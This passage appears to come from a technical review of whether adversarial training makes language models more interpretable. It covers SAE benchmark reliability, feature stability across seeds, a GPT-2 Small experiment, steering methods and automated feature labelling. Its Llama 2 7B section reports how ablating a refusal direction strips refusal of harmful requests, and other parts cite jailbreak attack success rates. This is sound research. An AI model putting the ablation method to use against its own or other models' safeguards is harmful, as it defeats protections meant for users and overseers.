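SAEBench applies eight metrics to more than 200 SAEs, mainly on Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M. The SAEs that reconstructed activations best did not reliably score best on the other metrics. Metrics based on human-labelled concepts, such as professions or spelling, also gave substantially different patterns on the two models. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the smaller model represents those concepts more weakly. GPT-2 Small has even fewer weights than Pythia-160M, so its low scores for such concepts could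 reflect the model's size.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) tested the metrics themselves by running each evaluation five times on the same SAE for Gemma-2-2B. He changed only the random seed, so any spread in the scores was noise in the metric. He used this spread to compute the smallest difference between two single runs that would be reliable at the 95% level.

| Metric | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
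|---|---|---|
| Probing with five SAE features, 113 datasets | 0.800 | 0.008 |
| Automatic labelling of features | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Probing with one SAE feature, 5 datasets | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| Spurious correlation removal, 500 features | 0.351 | 0.086 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 50 features | 0.094 | 0.083 |

The last two metrics switch off the features most closely tied to one property and check whether a classifier loses that property and nothing else. Chanin advises against using either. In a synthetic test with known true features, an SAE that was perfect by construction scored lower on spurious correlation removal than 11 of 35 trained SAEs. With 500 features switched off, both scores fell as training went on, which would imply that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one.

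He also trained four closely related kinds of SAE from three seeds each. Only seven of the 34 metrics distinguished the four kinds clearly better than chance. Four of the seven were reconstruction measures, and squared error separated SAEs better than any other metric he tested. That result supports using squared error to rank SAEs trained on the same activations. A robust model and its control have different activations, so the result does not extend to comparing their SAEs without a correction for scale and variance. Chanin did not audit the absorption metric, because he regards it as a test for one specific failure, not a general measure of quality.

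### Different seeds, different features

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs on one feed-forward block of Pythia-160M. Each had about 32,000 features and saw the same data in the same order, so only the starting weights differed. They paired the features one-to-one with the Hungarian algorithm, which maximizes the average cosine similarity between paired features. They counted a feature as shared if matching by encoder directions and matching by decoder directions gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases.

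Only 42% of the features were shared between seeds. For an SAE with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared. Among nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of the features in any one appeared in none of the others. Larger dictionaries and more active features reduced the overlap, and longer training increased it. TopK SAEs were more sensitive to the seed than SAEs trained with the older penalty on *z*. Many of the unshared features were still easy to describe, such as one that activated on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. If an experimenter finds a sensible feature in the robust model's SAE and none like it in the control's, the difference could therefore be due to the seed.

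Results for GPT-2 are more encouraging. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 features each on its layer 7 residual stream. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. They counted a feature as reappearing if the other SAE had any decoder direction with a cosine of at least 0.7 to the feature's own. This rule is more lenient than Paulo and Belrose's, so the percentages are not directly comparable. Most features reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none.

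The stable features accounted for most of the SAEs' ability to reconstruct the activations and preserve the model's predictions. The unstable ones were active on fewer tokens (about 0.18%, against 0.44%), and their descriptions more often mentioned word fragments, capital letters or punctuation. But the unstable features of different SAEs pointed into much the same lower-dimensional part of activation space. The SAEs seem to find the same structure there and divide it up differently, so the number and names of the individual features vary from one SAE to another.

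To compare a robust model with its control, an experimenter needs to know how well two SAEs trained on the same model agree. If two control SAEs share 75% of their features, and a control SAE and a robust SAE share 60%, differences between the language models explain at most 15 percentage points of the mismatch. Matching by cosine also assumes that a direction has the same meaning in both models, which is reasonable only if they started from the same checkpoint. A cosine threshold of 0.7 allows an angle of up to about 46 degrees. If further training has rotated a concept's direction by 35 degrees, as happened to some harmfulness directions in the probing studies, a little variation between seeds is enough to make the match fail.

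Because both models read the same text, the experimenter can instead match features by the tokens on which they are active, which does not depend on direction. Based on work with an image model, DINOv2, *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) suggests that comparisons between seeds report both how many matched pairs have a high cosine similarity and how many pass a test of their effect on the model's output. Another option is a crosscoder, an SAE variant that learns one dictionary for both models at once and so makes matching unnecessary.

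### Training matched SAEs

A matched pair of SAEs uses activations from the same layer of the two models, on the same text. This text should not overlap with the text used to train the models. The SAEs need the same design, dictionary size, sparsity and number of training steps. Before training, the experimenter can subtract each model's average activation and divide by one number per model, chosen so that the average squared entry is 1. The squared error per entry then equals the share of variance the SAE leaves unexplained, so the two models' errors are comparable.

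Karvonen and colleagues recommend training SAEs at several sparsities, with L0 between 20 and 200, because many scores depend strongly on sparsity. If the robust model does better at only one sparsity, that setting may simply suit it better. Each model also needs SAEs trained from at least three random seeds.

Training SAEs with several seeds does not replace repeating the language-model training. If the control's SAE error differs by 3% between two language-model training runs, a 3% gap between the control and the robust model is not evidence of a real difference between them.

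### The GPT-2 Small experiment

Elimadi compared SAEs of adversarially trained and ordinary versions of GPT-2 Small, a model with 124 million weights, in what was to his knowledge the first study of its kind. He first tried to train both versions from scratch on 9.9 billion tokens, but the resulting ordinary model completed only 55.4% of prompts correctly on the main task, where guessing gives about 50%. A version trained against a one-step attack had a loss of 1.20 under that attack and 24.70 under a ten-step one, so it had learned to defeat the weak attack without becoming robust. He therefore continued training from the public GPT-2 checkpoint and used the ten-step attack throughout.

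All the models saw the same billion tokens from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, in the same order. The control minimised the ordinary loss. The robust models minimised

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{clean}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$$

where the adversarial loss comes from text whose token embeddings the attack has perturbed. Elimadi limited each token's perturbation to 5%, 7.5% or 10% of the average embedding length and set α to 0.2 or 0.5, which gave six robust models.

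The main task was indirect object identification. In a prompt such as "When Anna and Tom left the shop, Tom handed the keys to", the model should continue with "Anna". The score is the logit of the right name minus that of the wrong one, and accuracy is the share of 1,000 prompts where this difference is positive. Elimadi chose the most robust of the models whose losses under the one-step and ten-step attacks differed by at most 0.10, to guard against the failure he had seen earlier. The ten-step attack raised the control's loss by 1.642 nats (the unit of loss when it uses natural logarithms) and the chosen model's by 0.362. Accuracy was 99.6% for the control and 99.4% for the robust model, but it does not measure how far the right name leads.

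Elimadi then trained three BatchTopK SAEs for each model on the residual stream entering block 8 of 12. Each SAE had 12,288 features, with 32 active per token on average. He trained each one on 300 million tokens that he had not used to train the models.

| | Control | Robust model |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error (average of three seeds) | 1.1601 | 1.1293 |
| Features active on indirect object identification | 1,612 | 1,196 |
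| Features needed for 90% of the attribution on that task | 343 | 276 |
| Features active on Greater-Than | 563 | 360 |

The reconstruction error was 2.65% lower in the robust model. The standard deviation across SAE seeds was at most 0.0022, far smaller than the gap of 0.031, so the choice of SAE seed does not explain the result. No SAE had more than one dead feature.

Attribution estimates how much each feature contributes to the score. For every feature, Elimadi multiplied the slope of the score with respect to that feature by the change in the feature when he swapped the two names in the prompt. He then counted how many features, from the largest contribution down, made up 90% of the total. The robust model needed 276 of the 1,196 features on its list (23%), and the other model needed 343 of 1,612 (21%). The robust model's contributions were therefore no more concentrated, and it needed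 fewer features because its list was shorter. Its counts were lower for all three SAE seeds on both tasks.

The other task, Greater-Than, uses sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", which the model should complete with a number above 32. The score is the probability of the years that fit minus the probability of those that do not. It was 0.706 for the original checkpoint, 0.671 for the control and 0.442 for the robust model. Adversarial training lowered this score by about a third, although it had barely changed accuracy on names. Elimadi does not treat the Greater-Than feature counts as an independent result, because a model that does the task less well may use fewer features without any of them being cleaner. The same doubt applies less strongly to the rest of the comparison, since the robust model may have lost other skills that he did not measure.

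### The size of the circuits

Elimadi also measured something that needs no SAE. A circuit is the part of a network that is enough to produce a behaviour. He described GPT-2 Small as a graph of 144 attention heads (the units that move information between tokens) and 12 feed-forward blocks, joined by 32,491 edges. He scored each edge by an estimate of its effect on the task, kept the *k* edges with the largest scores, and gave every other edge the value it would have had on a prompt with the names swapped. Faithfulness is

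$$F(k) = \frac{Y(\text{circuit}_k) - Y(\text{corrupt})}{Y(\text{clean}) - Y(\text{corrupt})}$$

where *Y* is the logit difference. If the full model gives 3 on the original prompt and −3 on the swapped one, a circuit that gives 2.4 has a faithfulness of 90%.

| Faithfulness required | Edges, control | Edges, robust model |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 |
| 80% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
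| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

Elimadi regards subgraphs below 85% as too unfaithful to count as circuits. From 90% upwards, the robust model's circuit was four to eight times smaller. These numbers record the first point at which each model reached a level on a fixed list of sizes, and the list roughly doubles at each step. The underlying values, which he gives in an appendix, make the advantage look less dramatic:

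| Edges kept | Faithfulness, control | Faithfulness, robust model |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| 1,000 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| 2,000 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| 4,000 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| 8,000 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| 16,000 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

The robust model reached 97% with 2,000 edges but fell to 92% with 4,000. If we require a circuit to stay above 95% as edges are added, the robust model needs 8,000 edges and the control 16,000, so the ratio is two rather than eight. The control stayed between 87% and 91% from 1,000 to 8,000 edges, so a small shift in its curve would greatly change the number of edges it needs to reach 90%. Elimadi ran the measurement once per model, on one set of 200 prompts, and computed no confidence intervals.

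Resistance to perturbation may also account for part of the result. Every edge outside the circuit carries a value from the wrong prompt, which disturbs the computation. A model that suppresses such disturbances would come close to full faithfulness with fewer edges in its circuit than the control, even if both solved the task in the same way. Elimadi showed that the robust model resists small changes to its token embeddings, but whether it also resists this kind of disturbance is an open question. Either way, an edge between two attention heads has no label saying what it represents, and a smaller circuit has fewer parts to explain but doesn't make any of them more concept-like.

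### All seven models and a second corpus

Elimadi repeated the measurements on every model he had trained. The table lists the models from least to most robust. The reconstruction errors differ slightly from those given earlier because he used a fixed activation threshold here. The feature counts are averages over three SAE seeds.

| Attack limit, α | Rise in loss under attack | SAE error | Features active on names task | Edges for 90% | Edges for 95% | Greater-Than score |
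|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 1.642 | 1.1528 | 1,601 | 4,000 | 16,000 | 0.671 |
| 5%, 0.2 | 0.655 | 1.1315 | 1,483 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 0.609 |
| 7.5%, 0.2 | 0.556 | 1.1277 | 1,408 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 0.584 |
| 10%, 0.2 | 0.495 | 1.1242 | 1,371 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 0.554 |
| 5%, 0.5 | 0.494 | 1.1432 | 1,370 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 0.559 |
| 7.5%, 0.5 | 0.413 | 1.1301 | 1,266 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 0.500 |
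| 10%, 0.5 | 0.362 | 1.1260 | 1,182 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 0.442 |

The models with limits of 5% and 7.5% and α at 0.2 did not pass the check on the weak attack. The number of active features falls steadily as robustness rises, but the Greater-Than score falls almost as steadily, so it is hard to tell whether the models became simpler or lost ability.

By contrast, the SAE error does not always fall as robustness rises. All six robust models have a lower error than the control, but at each attack limit, raising α from 0.2 to 0.5 made the model more robust and slightly increased its error. Elimadi calls these increases small irregularities between models of similar robustness. They could also mean that raw error combines two effects, such as a change in structure and a change in activation length.

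He also trained one control and one robust model on FineWeb, another collection of web text. The SAE error was 1.077 for the robust model and 1.089 for the control, a gap of about 1.1%, which is less than half the gap on OpenWebText. On the names task, the robust model had 1,126 active features and the control had 1,549. The robust model needed 1,000 edges for 90% faithfulness and 2,000 for 95%, while the control needed 4,000 and 8,000. Every difference was in the same direction as on OpenWebText. But the controls for the two datasets differ by a factor of two in the edges they need for 95% faithfulness, and with one training run per setting, we can't tell how much of that difference comes from the text and how much from chance.

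### Easier to rebuild, whatever the activations mean

As in the robust image networks, the lower reconstruction error could mean that the model has fewer, cleaner features, or only that its activations vary less or along fewer directions. Suppose a model's activations vary along three directions with variances of 9, 4 and 1, and an SAE captures the two largest. It misses 1/14 of the variance, or 7%. If adversarial training halves the smallest variance, the SAE misses 0.5/13.5, or 4%, regardless of what that direction represented.

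Elimadi does not report explained variance. The closest figure is the SAE's training loss on activations he had scaled to the same length, which was 0.0877 for the control and 0.0768 for the robust model. Because the average squared entry is 1 after this scaling, the SAEs missed about 8.8% and 7.7% of the activations' squared length, a relative fall of about 12%. Scale therefore does not explain the robust model's lower error. If anything, the raw error understates the improvement, and the raw and normalised errors are consistent if the robust model's activations are roughly 5% longer. But squared length includes whatever is common to all activations, which is easy to rebuild and does not distinguish one input from another. If adversarial training lengthened that common part, the normalised error would fall even if the SAE captured the differences between inputs no better.

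His appendix does contain two measures of how the variance is spread. For each model he computed the variance along each principal direction of the activations, sorted from largest to smallest, and fitted the rule

$$\lambda_i \propto i^{-a}$$

to the directions ranked 6 to 691 of 768. A larger exponent *a* means that the variance falls off faster, so the activations are closer to being low-dimensional. At the layer where he trained the SAEs, the exponent rose from 0.807 in the control to 0.838 in the most robust model. Averaged over layers, it rose with every step in robustness, from 0.923 to 0.987.

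Elimadi uses these numbers to argue that the SAE result is not an artefact of the SAEs, since a measure that involves no SAE gives the same trend. That is a fair argument against a fault in the SAE training, but it also supports the more mundane explanation, because a faster fall-off would make activations easier to rebuild regardless of their content. By a rough calculation, the effect is large enough to matter. Under the fitted rule, the directions ranked 101 to 691 hold about 51.2% of the variance in the fitted range when the exponent is 0.807 and 49.5% when it is 0.838. That is a fall of about 3%, close to the 2.65% fall in raw error, although the exact figure depends on where the cut is made.

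The other measure is the participation ratio,

$$\text{PR} = \frac{\big(\sum_i \lambda_i\big)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

which equals 4 if the variance is split equally among four directions. It was 3.815 for the control and 3.716 for the most robust model, but the least robust of the six adversarially trained models had a lower value than either, 3.689. With 768 directions available, a value below 4 means that a handful of them dominate the total. The ratio mostly describes those few, and is weak evidence about the hundreds of smaller directions in which most features presumably lie.

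To separate the two explanations, the experimenter can train SAEs on random vectors drawn, for each model, from a Gaussian distribution with the same mean and covariance as that model's activations. These vectors have the same spread of variance as the real activations but no features. If the robust model's random vectors are also easier to reconstruct, by about the same amount, the spread of variance is enough to explain the gap. If the gap is larger for the real activations, their sparse structure has changed as well.

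Even a gap that survived this test would show only that the robust model suits an SAE better. Elimadi's paper, including its appendices, does not test what the features mean. He comes closest when he switches off the 100 features with the largest contributions, one at a time, and measures how much the model's next-word predictions change. Switching off a feature that serves only the names task should change them less. The changes were generally smaller for the robust model's features, but the order on the names task was reversed for one of the three SAE seeds, and he reports the result only as a tendency. The experiment measures how specific a feature's effect is, and people may still be unable to describe a feature with a very specific effect.

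The experiment covers one small model, one type of attack and one layer. Saiyed, Sadiekh and Agarwal (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders*, used much larger models, from 2 to 70 billion weights, but asked a different question. They inserted existing SAEs into the models without changing the weights, so that later layers received only the reconstructed activations. Across six models, the median success rate of GCG, the attack that appends a string of tokens, fell from 55.0% to 19.05%. One possible explanation is that attacks rely partly on the portion of the activation that an SAE fails to reconstruct. If adversarial training also acts mainly on that portion, a robust model and its control could have nearly identical lists of features, and the experimenter would have to look for the difference in the reconstruction errors.

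## Testing whether steering works better or worse

A probe or sparse autoencoder can find a direction that the language model never uses. Testing whether a behaviour depends on a direction requires steering, which means changing the activation along that direction and observing the output. If adversarial training gave a concept a cleaner direction, steering along it should change that concept and little else. But adversarial training also makes the model resist perturbations, so a robust model may be harder to steer even if its concepts have become clearer.

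### Adding a direction and removing one

The usual steering vector is a difference between averages. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, built theirs from multiple-choice questions, each with one answer that shows a behaviour and one that does not. They computed

$$v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[a(x_i,y_i^+)-a(x_i,y_i^-)\big]$$

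where *a(x, y)* is the activation at one layer when answer *y* follows question *x*. On new questions they added λ*v* to the activation at the last token, and the multiplier λ set the strength.

Because *v* is the average gap between the two kinds of answer, λ = 1 moves an activation by that gap. This makes λ a fairer unit than raw length for comparing two models. If training doubled every activation, *v* would double too, and λ = 1 would still move them by the same relative amount.

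Directional ablation removes a direction instead. If *r* is the direction scaled to length 1, the new activation is

$$h' = h - (r\cdot h)\,r$$

In the earlier example, the activation (4, 3) has a score of 4.8 along (0.6, 0.8). Ablation subtracts (2.88, 3.84) and leaves (1.12, −0.84), whose score is zero. Ablation always removes the whole component, so it has no strength to adjust.

Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, point out that adding a direction tests whether it is sufficient to produce a behaviour, while ablating it tests whether it is necessary. If a model has two separate routes to a behaviour, adding either direction could produce it, but ablating one would leave the other working.

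They tried both interventions on refusal in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B, using one to five directions. One direction was enough to control the refusal of harmful requests, and adding more helped little. Three extraction methods gave different directions that worked about equally well. But when a prompt told the model to refuse everything, even five directions did not reliably control refusal. A measurement on harmful requests therefore covers only one kind of refusal, and it uses one of several directions that work about equally well.

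### Scoring strength and fluency together

Tan and colleagues measured the logit of the answer that shows the behaviour minus the logit of the other answer, at seven values of λ from −1.5 to 1.5. They defined steerability as the slope of the straight line that best fits the average difference at each λ. If the average difference is −2 at λ = −1, 1 at λ = 0 and 4 at λ = 1, the slope is 3. This measure works for a choice between two answers, but it can't detect damage to longer text.

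One remedy is to count a steered answer as a success only if it both shows the behaviour and is coherent. Wang and colleagues do this by multiplying two yes-or-no judgements. If 40 of 50 steered answers show the behaviour and 10 of those are gibberish, the score is 60%. When they removed three or five directions from Qwen, the answers became less coherent and the score fell, although a count of refusals alone might have looked like progress.

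Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, used finer grades. A language model rated each steered answer 0, 1 or 2 for how well it included the concept (*C*), how well it addressed the instruction (*I*) and how fluent it was (*F*). The overall score is the harmonic mean

$$S = \frac{3}{1/C+1/I+1/F}$$

which counts as 0 if any grade is 0. Grades of 2, 1 and 1 give 1.2, so a heavy dose of the concept cannot make up for broken text. For each concept they tried 14 strengths, picked the best one on half of the instructions and reported the score on the other half, so that a lucky strength would not inflate the result.

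The benchmark covers 500 concepts in two Gemma models. It also tests how well each method detects a concept in text, which allows a direct comparison between detection and steering.

| Method | Detecting the concept (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Difference between averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
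| SAE feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

The linear probe and the difference between averages detected concepts equally well, but the probe steered less than half as well. So steering may not improve even if a probe can detect a concept more easily in a robust model.

The ranking of the methods is less certain. *AxBench* drew its concepts from automatically written SAE labels, which Wu and colleagues admit are often shallow. A reply, *Steering LLMs?* (2026), reports that SAEs can outperform simple baselines. The gap between prompts and vectors may also come partly from how experimenters add the vector. *Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) found that a prompt changes the activations strongly at some tokens and barely at others. Its method, which estimates a separate steering strength for each token, did better than existing steering methods.

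Comparing two models requires testing more than one steering strength. In *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) steered three small models towards 150 concepts and labelled 1.4 million answers as under-steered, successful or over-steered. As the strength increased, the share of successes rose and then fell. It averaged 11% to 23% across all strengths, depending on the model and method. With probe directions, the useful strengths for Llama 3.2 3B were less than a twentieth of those for the other two models.

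Suppose an experimenter measures the whole curve for a control and two robust models. This invented table gives the percentage of answers that show the concept and remain coherent.

| Model | λ = 0 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 | λ = 2 | λ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 0 | 15 | 40 | 20 | 0 |
| Robust model A | 0 | 5 | 15 | 40 | 20 |
| Robust model B | 0 | 15 | 60 | 35 | 5 |

Model A needs twice the steering strength to match the control, so it is more resistant. Its best result is no better than the control's, so there is no sign of a cleaner direction. Testing only at λ = 1 would have made it look much harder to steer. In model B, steering brings out the concept in more answers than in the control before the text breaks down, as expected if its direction were cleaner. But model B could also have the same direction as the control and tolerate the vector's side effects better.

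### What makes a steering vector unreliable

Steering often fails in models that have had no adversarial training. Tan and colleagues tested steering on 40 datasets, each covering one behaviour, in Llama 2 7B and a 14-billion-weight Qwen model. For several behaviours, the vector pushed the model the wrong way on almost half of the inputs. Averaging can hide this, because a slope of 4 on half the inputs and −2 on the other half gives the same average as a slope of 1 on every input. Part of the variation depended on whether the answer showing the behaviour was labelled A or B, or was "Yes" or "No", even though the researchers had balanced these labels when building the vectors.

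They also found that steerability depended mostly on the dataset and much less on the model. An experiment should therefore test a robust model and its control on several behaviours, the same for both, since a difference on one behaviour may reflect only that behaviour's dataset.

Properties of the activations predict some of the failures. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, studied 36 datasets on Llama 2 7B. Steering was more reliable when the individual activation differences pointed in similar directions, and when positive and negative examples were well separated along the steering vector. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, extended this to six newer models and 38 datasets. Their best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio,

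$$\text{SNR} = \frac{\lVert v\rVert^2}{\operatorname{Tr}\Sigma^+ + \operatorname{Tr}\Sigma^-}$$

where the two terms below the line add up the variance of every activation entry within the positive and within the negative examples. If the steering vector has length 6 and each class has a total variance of 12, the ratio is 36/24, or 1.5. Doubling all the activations leaves it unchanged. Across models and datasets it had a correlation of 0.76 with steerability.

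To see why, they built artificial activations from a known true direction and many overlapping noise features. The ratio correlated at 0.91 with how closely the steering vector pointed along the true direction, at −0.33 with the number of active noise features, and at about zero with the largest overlap between features. If this carries over to real models, better steering after adversarial training would suggest that the vector pointed in the right direction, but would be weak evidence about whether superposition had fallen. The evidence is correlational, and the tests used multiple-choice answers without checking fluency.

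*Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) found that changing the text and tokens whose activations supply the steering vector also substantially changed steering success in three instruction-tuned models, even with the same intervention. If adversarial training moves information to other tokens, choices that work for the control may produce a poor vector for the robust model.

In *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) found the directions in which a small change to the steering vector changes behaviour most abruptly. Typically only 1% to 5% of the vector's squared length lay along these directions. Removing that part rotated the vector by at most about 13 degrees but improved steering of open-ended text in all 25 conditions they tested.

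Adversarial training is designed to reduce sensitivity in such directions. An impure vector might therefore work better on a robust model even if the concept's own direction is unchanged, which is the second explanation for model B. Removing the abrupt part from both models' vectors before comparing them would help distinguish the two explanations.

### Refusal in Llama 2 7B

Abbas and colleagues made the most detailed measurement of this kind on adversarially trained language models. They compared the chat version of Llama 2 7B with two versions they had trained further using Casper and colleagues' code. The adversary perturbed the token embeddings in one version and the residual stream at the fourth layer in the other, which is the LAT model.

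For each model, they computed a refusal direction from 100 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions, using the activation at the last token in layer 14 of 32. They then ablated a direction at every layer and token and measured how often the model still refused 520 harmful requests, 420 from AdvBench and 100 written by GPT-4. A low refusal rate means refusal depended heavily on the ablated direction.

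| Model | Its own direction | The chat model's direction | The LAT model's direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard chat model | 20.38% | 20.38% | 10.77% |
| Embedding-space training | 38.08% | 24.04% | 13.65% |
| LAT | 16.92% | 25.77% | 16.92% |

After each model's own direction was removed, the LAT model refused least, and Abbas and colleagues conclude that it is more vulnerable on this measure than the other two. It clearly refused less than the embedding-trained model, but its difference from the chat model could easily be due to chance. The 95% intervals overlap (13.71% to 20.13% for LAT and 16.91% to 23.85% for the chat model). The gap is 18 requests out of 520, or 3.5 percentage points, with a standard error of about 2.4 points if the two rates are treated as independent.

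The order reverses when all the models are steered with the same direction. The LAT model then refused most often, whether the direction came from the chat model or from the LAT model itself. Its lead over the chat model is clearest with the LAT direction, where their intervals do not overlap. The results for the LAT and embedding-trained models are too close to distinguish with either direction.

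Two opposite effects of LAT would explain these results. Switching the chat model from its own direction to the LAT direction lowers refusal by 9.6 points, and then switching to the LAT model raises it by 6.2 points. In the other order, switching the model raises refusal by 5.4 points and switching the direction lowers it by 8.9. This suggests that the LAT model was somewhat harder to disturb, and that its activations also supplied a direction on which all three models depended more.

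Testing a model only with its own direction can overstate its resistance. The embedding-trained model's refusal rate was 38.08% with its own direction, apparently the strongest resistance, but 24.04% with the chat model's direction and 13.65% with the LAT model's. Most of the apparent resistance arose because the model's own direction missed much of what refusal depended on.

Abbas and colleagues also looked at how the activation differences between paired harmful and harmless instructions spread over components. As described earlier, the first two components' combined share was higher after LAT, but their individual shares changed by very different amounts.

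| Model | First component | Second component |
|---|---|---|
| Standard chat model | 49.43% | 4.76% |
| Embedding-space training | 43.76% | 4.79% |
| LAT | about 54% | about 20% |

Most of the gain came from the second component. They conclude that a single vector approximates refusal better after LAT, but the first component's share rose by only about five points, and they report no intervals. A component may also partly represent wording or topic as well as refusal, because the prompts came from AdvBench and Alpaca, which Lee and colleagues found a word counter could tell apart almost perfectly.

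However, in plots of activations at layers 1, 2, 8 and 20, harmful and harmless instructions were less separate after LAT. If separation predicts successful steering, the LAT direction should have worked worse. But the plots did not include layer 14, where the direction came from. They also showed only the two directions in which activations vary most, and the two classes may differ along another one. Computing the signal-to-noise ratio at layer 14 for all three models would show whether the LAT direction is an exception to the link between separation and successful steering.

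When Abbas and colleagues repeated the test with directions taken from and removed at other layers, layer 14 stayed the most effective in every model. At layers 2 to 4, removing the direction made the LAT model give unusually many invalid answers. They suggest that the perturbations during training might explain this at layer 4, but have no explanation for layers 2 and 3. An invalid answer is not a refusal, so the refusal rate alone cannot distinguish a model that answers from one that produces nonsense. Their main results list refusal rates but not the number of invalid answers.

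The study also covers only one model family and has no matched control. It does not report refusal rates without ablation, so some of the differences between models may have already existed. The researchers did not ablate an unrelated direction for comparison either.

### A clean direction, a robust model or a poor vector

If steering along a simple average works easily, that suggests the representation is compact, because the average captures most of what the behaviour depends on. The LAT direction's success in all three models supports this reading for refusal. But a compact representation may not be concept-like, since ablation could work just as cleanly on the arbitrary stored strings described earlier.

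Resistance to steering is harder to interpret, because the model may resist the perturbation or the vector may point in the wrong direction. The table from Llama 2 7B suggests telling these apart by applying each model's vector to both models. If the robust model resists both vectors better than its control does, the model itself has become more resistant. If only the robust model's own vector fails, that vector is probably poor. If the robust model's vector works better than the control's in both models, the robust model's activations probably give a cleaner estimate of the direction.

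Each of these comparisons needs a baseline from an unrelated direction. For adding, a random vector of equal length works, though its effect is mild. For ablation, random directions are almost useless because an activation has such a small component along each one that removing it changes almost nothing. A stricter baseline is the difference between the average activations for two unrelated topics, chosen so that the removed component is about as long as the one under test.

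As with the smallest push, the test should use a harmless behaviour, such as a formal tone. No published work seems to compare steering on such a behaviour between an adversarially trained language model and its matched control.

### Resistance from other causes

The wording of the refusals in the training data can affect ablation without any adversary. In *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, Labunets (2026) studied OLMo-2 1B, a small open model. Refusals in training data often begin with the same word, such as "I" in "I'm sorry". Each training step then pushes the activations in nearly the same direction, so refusal ends up concentrated there. He measures concentration by the stable rank,

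$$\operatorname{sr}(M) = \frac{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}{\max_i \sigma_i^2}$$

where each row of *M* is the activation for one harmful prompt minus the average activation for harmless prompts, and the σ values are the matrix's singular values. The stable rank is 1 if all the rows lie along one line, and larger if they spread out.

Labunets then trained the model to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions, using refusals with 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different first tokens. He compared the resulting models at the point where each first refused about 60% of the time. When the first tokens were more varied, the stable rank was higher and ablating a single direction reduced refusal less.

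This is relevant to the Llama 2 7B results. If the component percentages in those results are shares of the squared singular values, the stable rank is 1 divided by the first share. That gives about 1.9 for LAT, 2.0 for the chat model and 2.3 for embedding-space training. Their refusal rates after each model's own direction was removed follow the same order. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, and the two studies build their matrices differently. But the match means that a difference in the text of the refusals could have produced results like these. A matched control trained on the same refusals would rule this out.

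Models can also resist steering by correcting themselves. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, asked five models to explain everyday subjects while steering them towards unrelated SAE features. Llama 3.3 70B sometimes began an off-topic answer, wrote something like "wait, that's not right", and then gave a better one while the steering continued. This happened in 3.8% of its answers and in under 1% of those from the four smaller models. The researchers saw no such restarts in 7,892 trials without steering.

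The effect peaked at moderate strengths, and an instruction to get back on track raised the share of successful corrections to 14.8%. All of this happened without an adversary. Training Llama 3.1 8B on examples of self-correction made it restart more often but not more successfully, so a model can learn to try to resist more often without getting better at it.

Self-correction of this kind is too rare in small models to explain the results from Llama 2 7B, but it could distort a comparison between larger models. If adversarial training included answers that recover from a bad start, the robust model might appear harder to steer because it restarts its answers, even though the vector affects its activations as strongly as before. McKenzie and colleagues split each answer into attempts and scored them separately. The first attempt's score is closer to the vector's immediate effect, and the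 difference between the first and last scores measures how much the model recovered.

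## Testing whether people can name a feature and predict when it is active

The direct test of a feature's legibility is to write down what the feature means, give only that description to someone else, and check whether they can predict when the feature is active in texts they have not seen. It works for an SAE feature, a single neuron, or a direction with a chosen cut-off. Probes, SAE statistics and steering give indirect evidence, since results on each can improve without any feature becoming easier to describe.

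### Writing a label and scoring it

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, automated the procedure. They ran ten million tokens of web text through language models and recorded where each SAE feature was active. For each feature, Llama 3.1 70B read 40 activating passages of 32 tokens, with the active tokens marked, and wrote a short description. A scoring model then read the description and new passages, and predicted which ones activate the feature.

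A feature's label depends on the passages used to write it. Paulo and colleagues found that using only the most strongly activating passages often gave precise labels that missed weaker activations, while using passages from the whole activation range sometimes gave labels that were too broad. Scores also depend on the test passages. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reports much lower scores on randomly chosen text than on a mixture of random and strongly activating text.

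When the scorer judges whole passages, the method is called detection. The usual score, written out in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025), is the share of correct predictions:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\mathbf{1}[\hat{y}_m = y_m]$$

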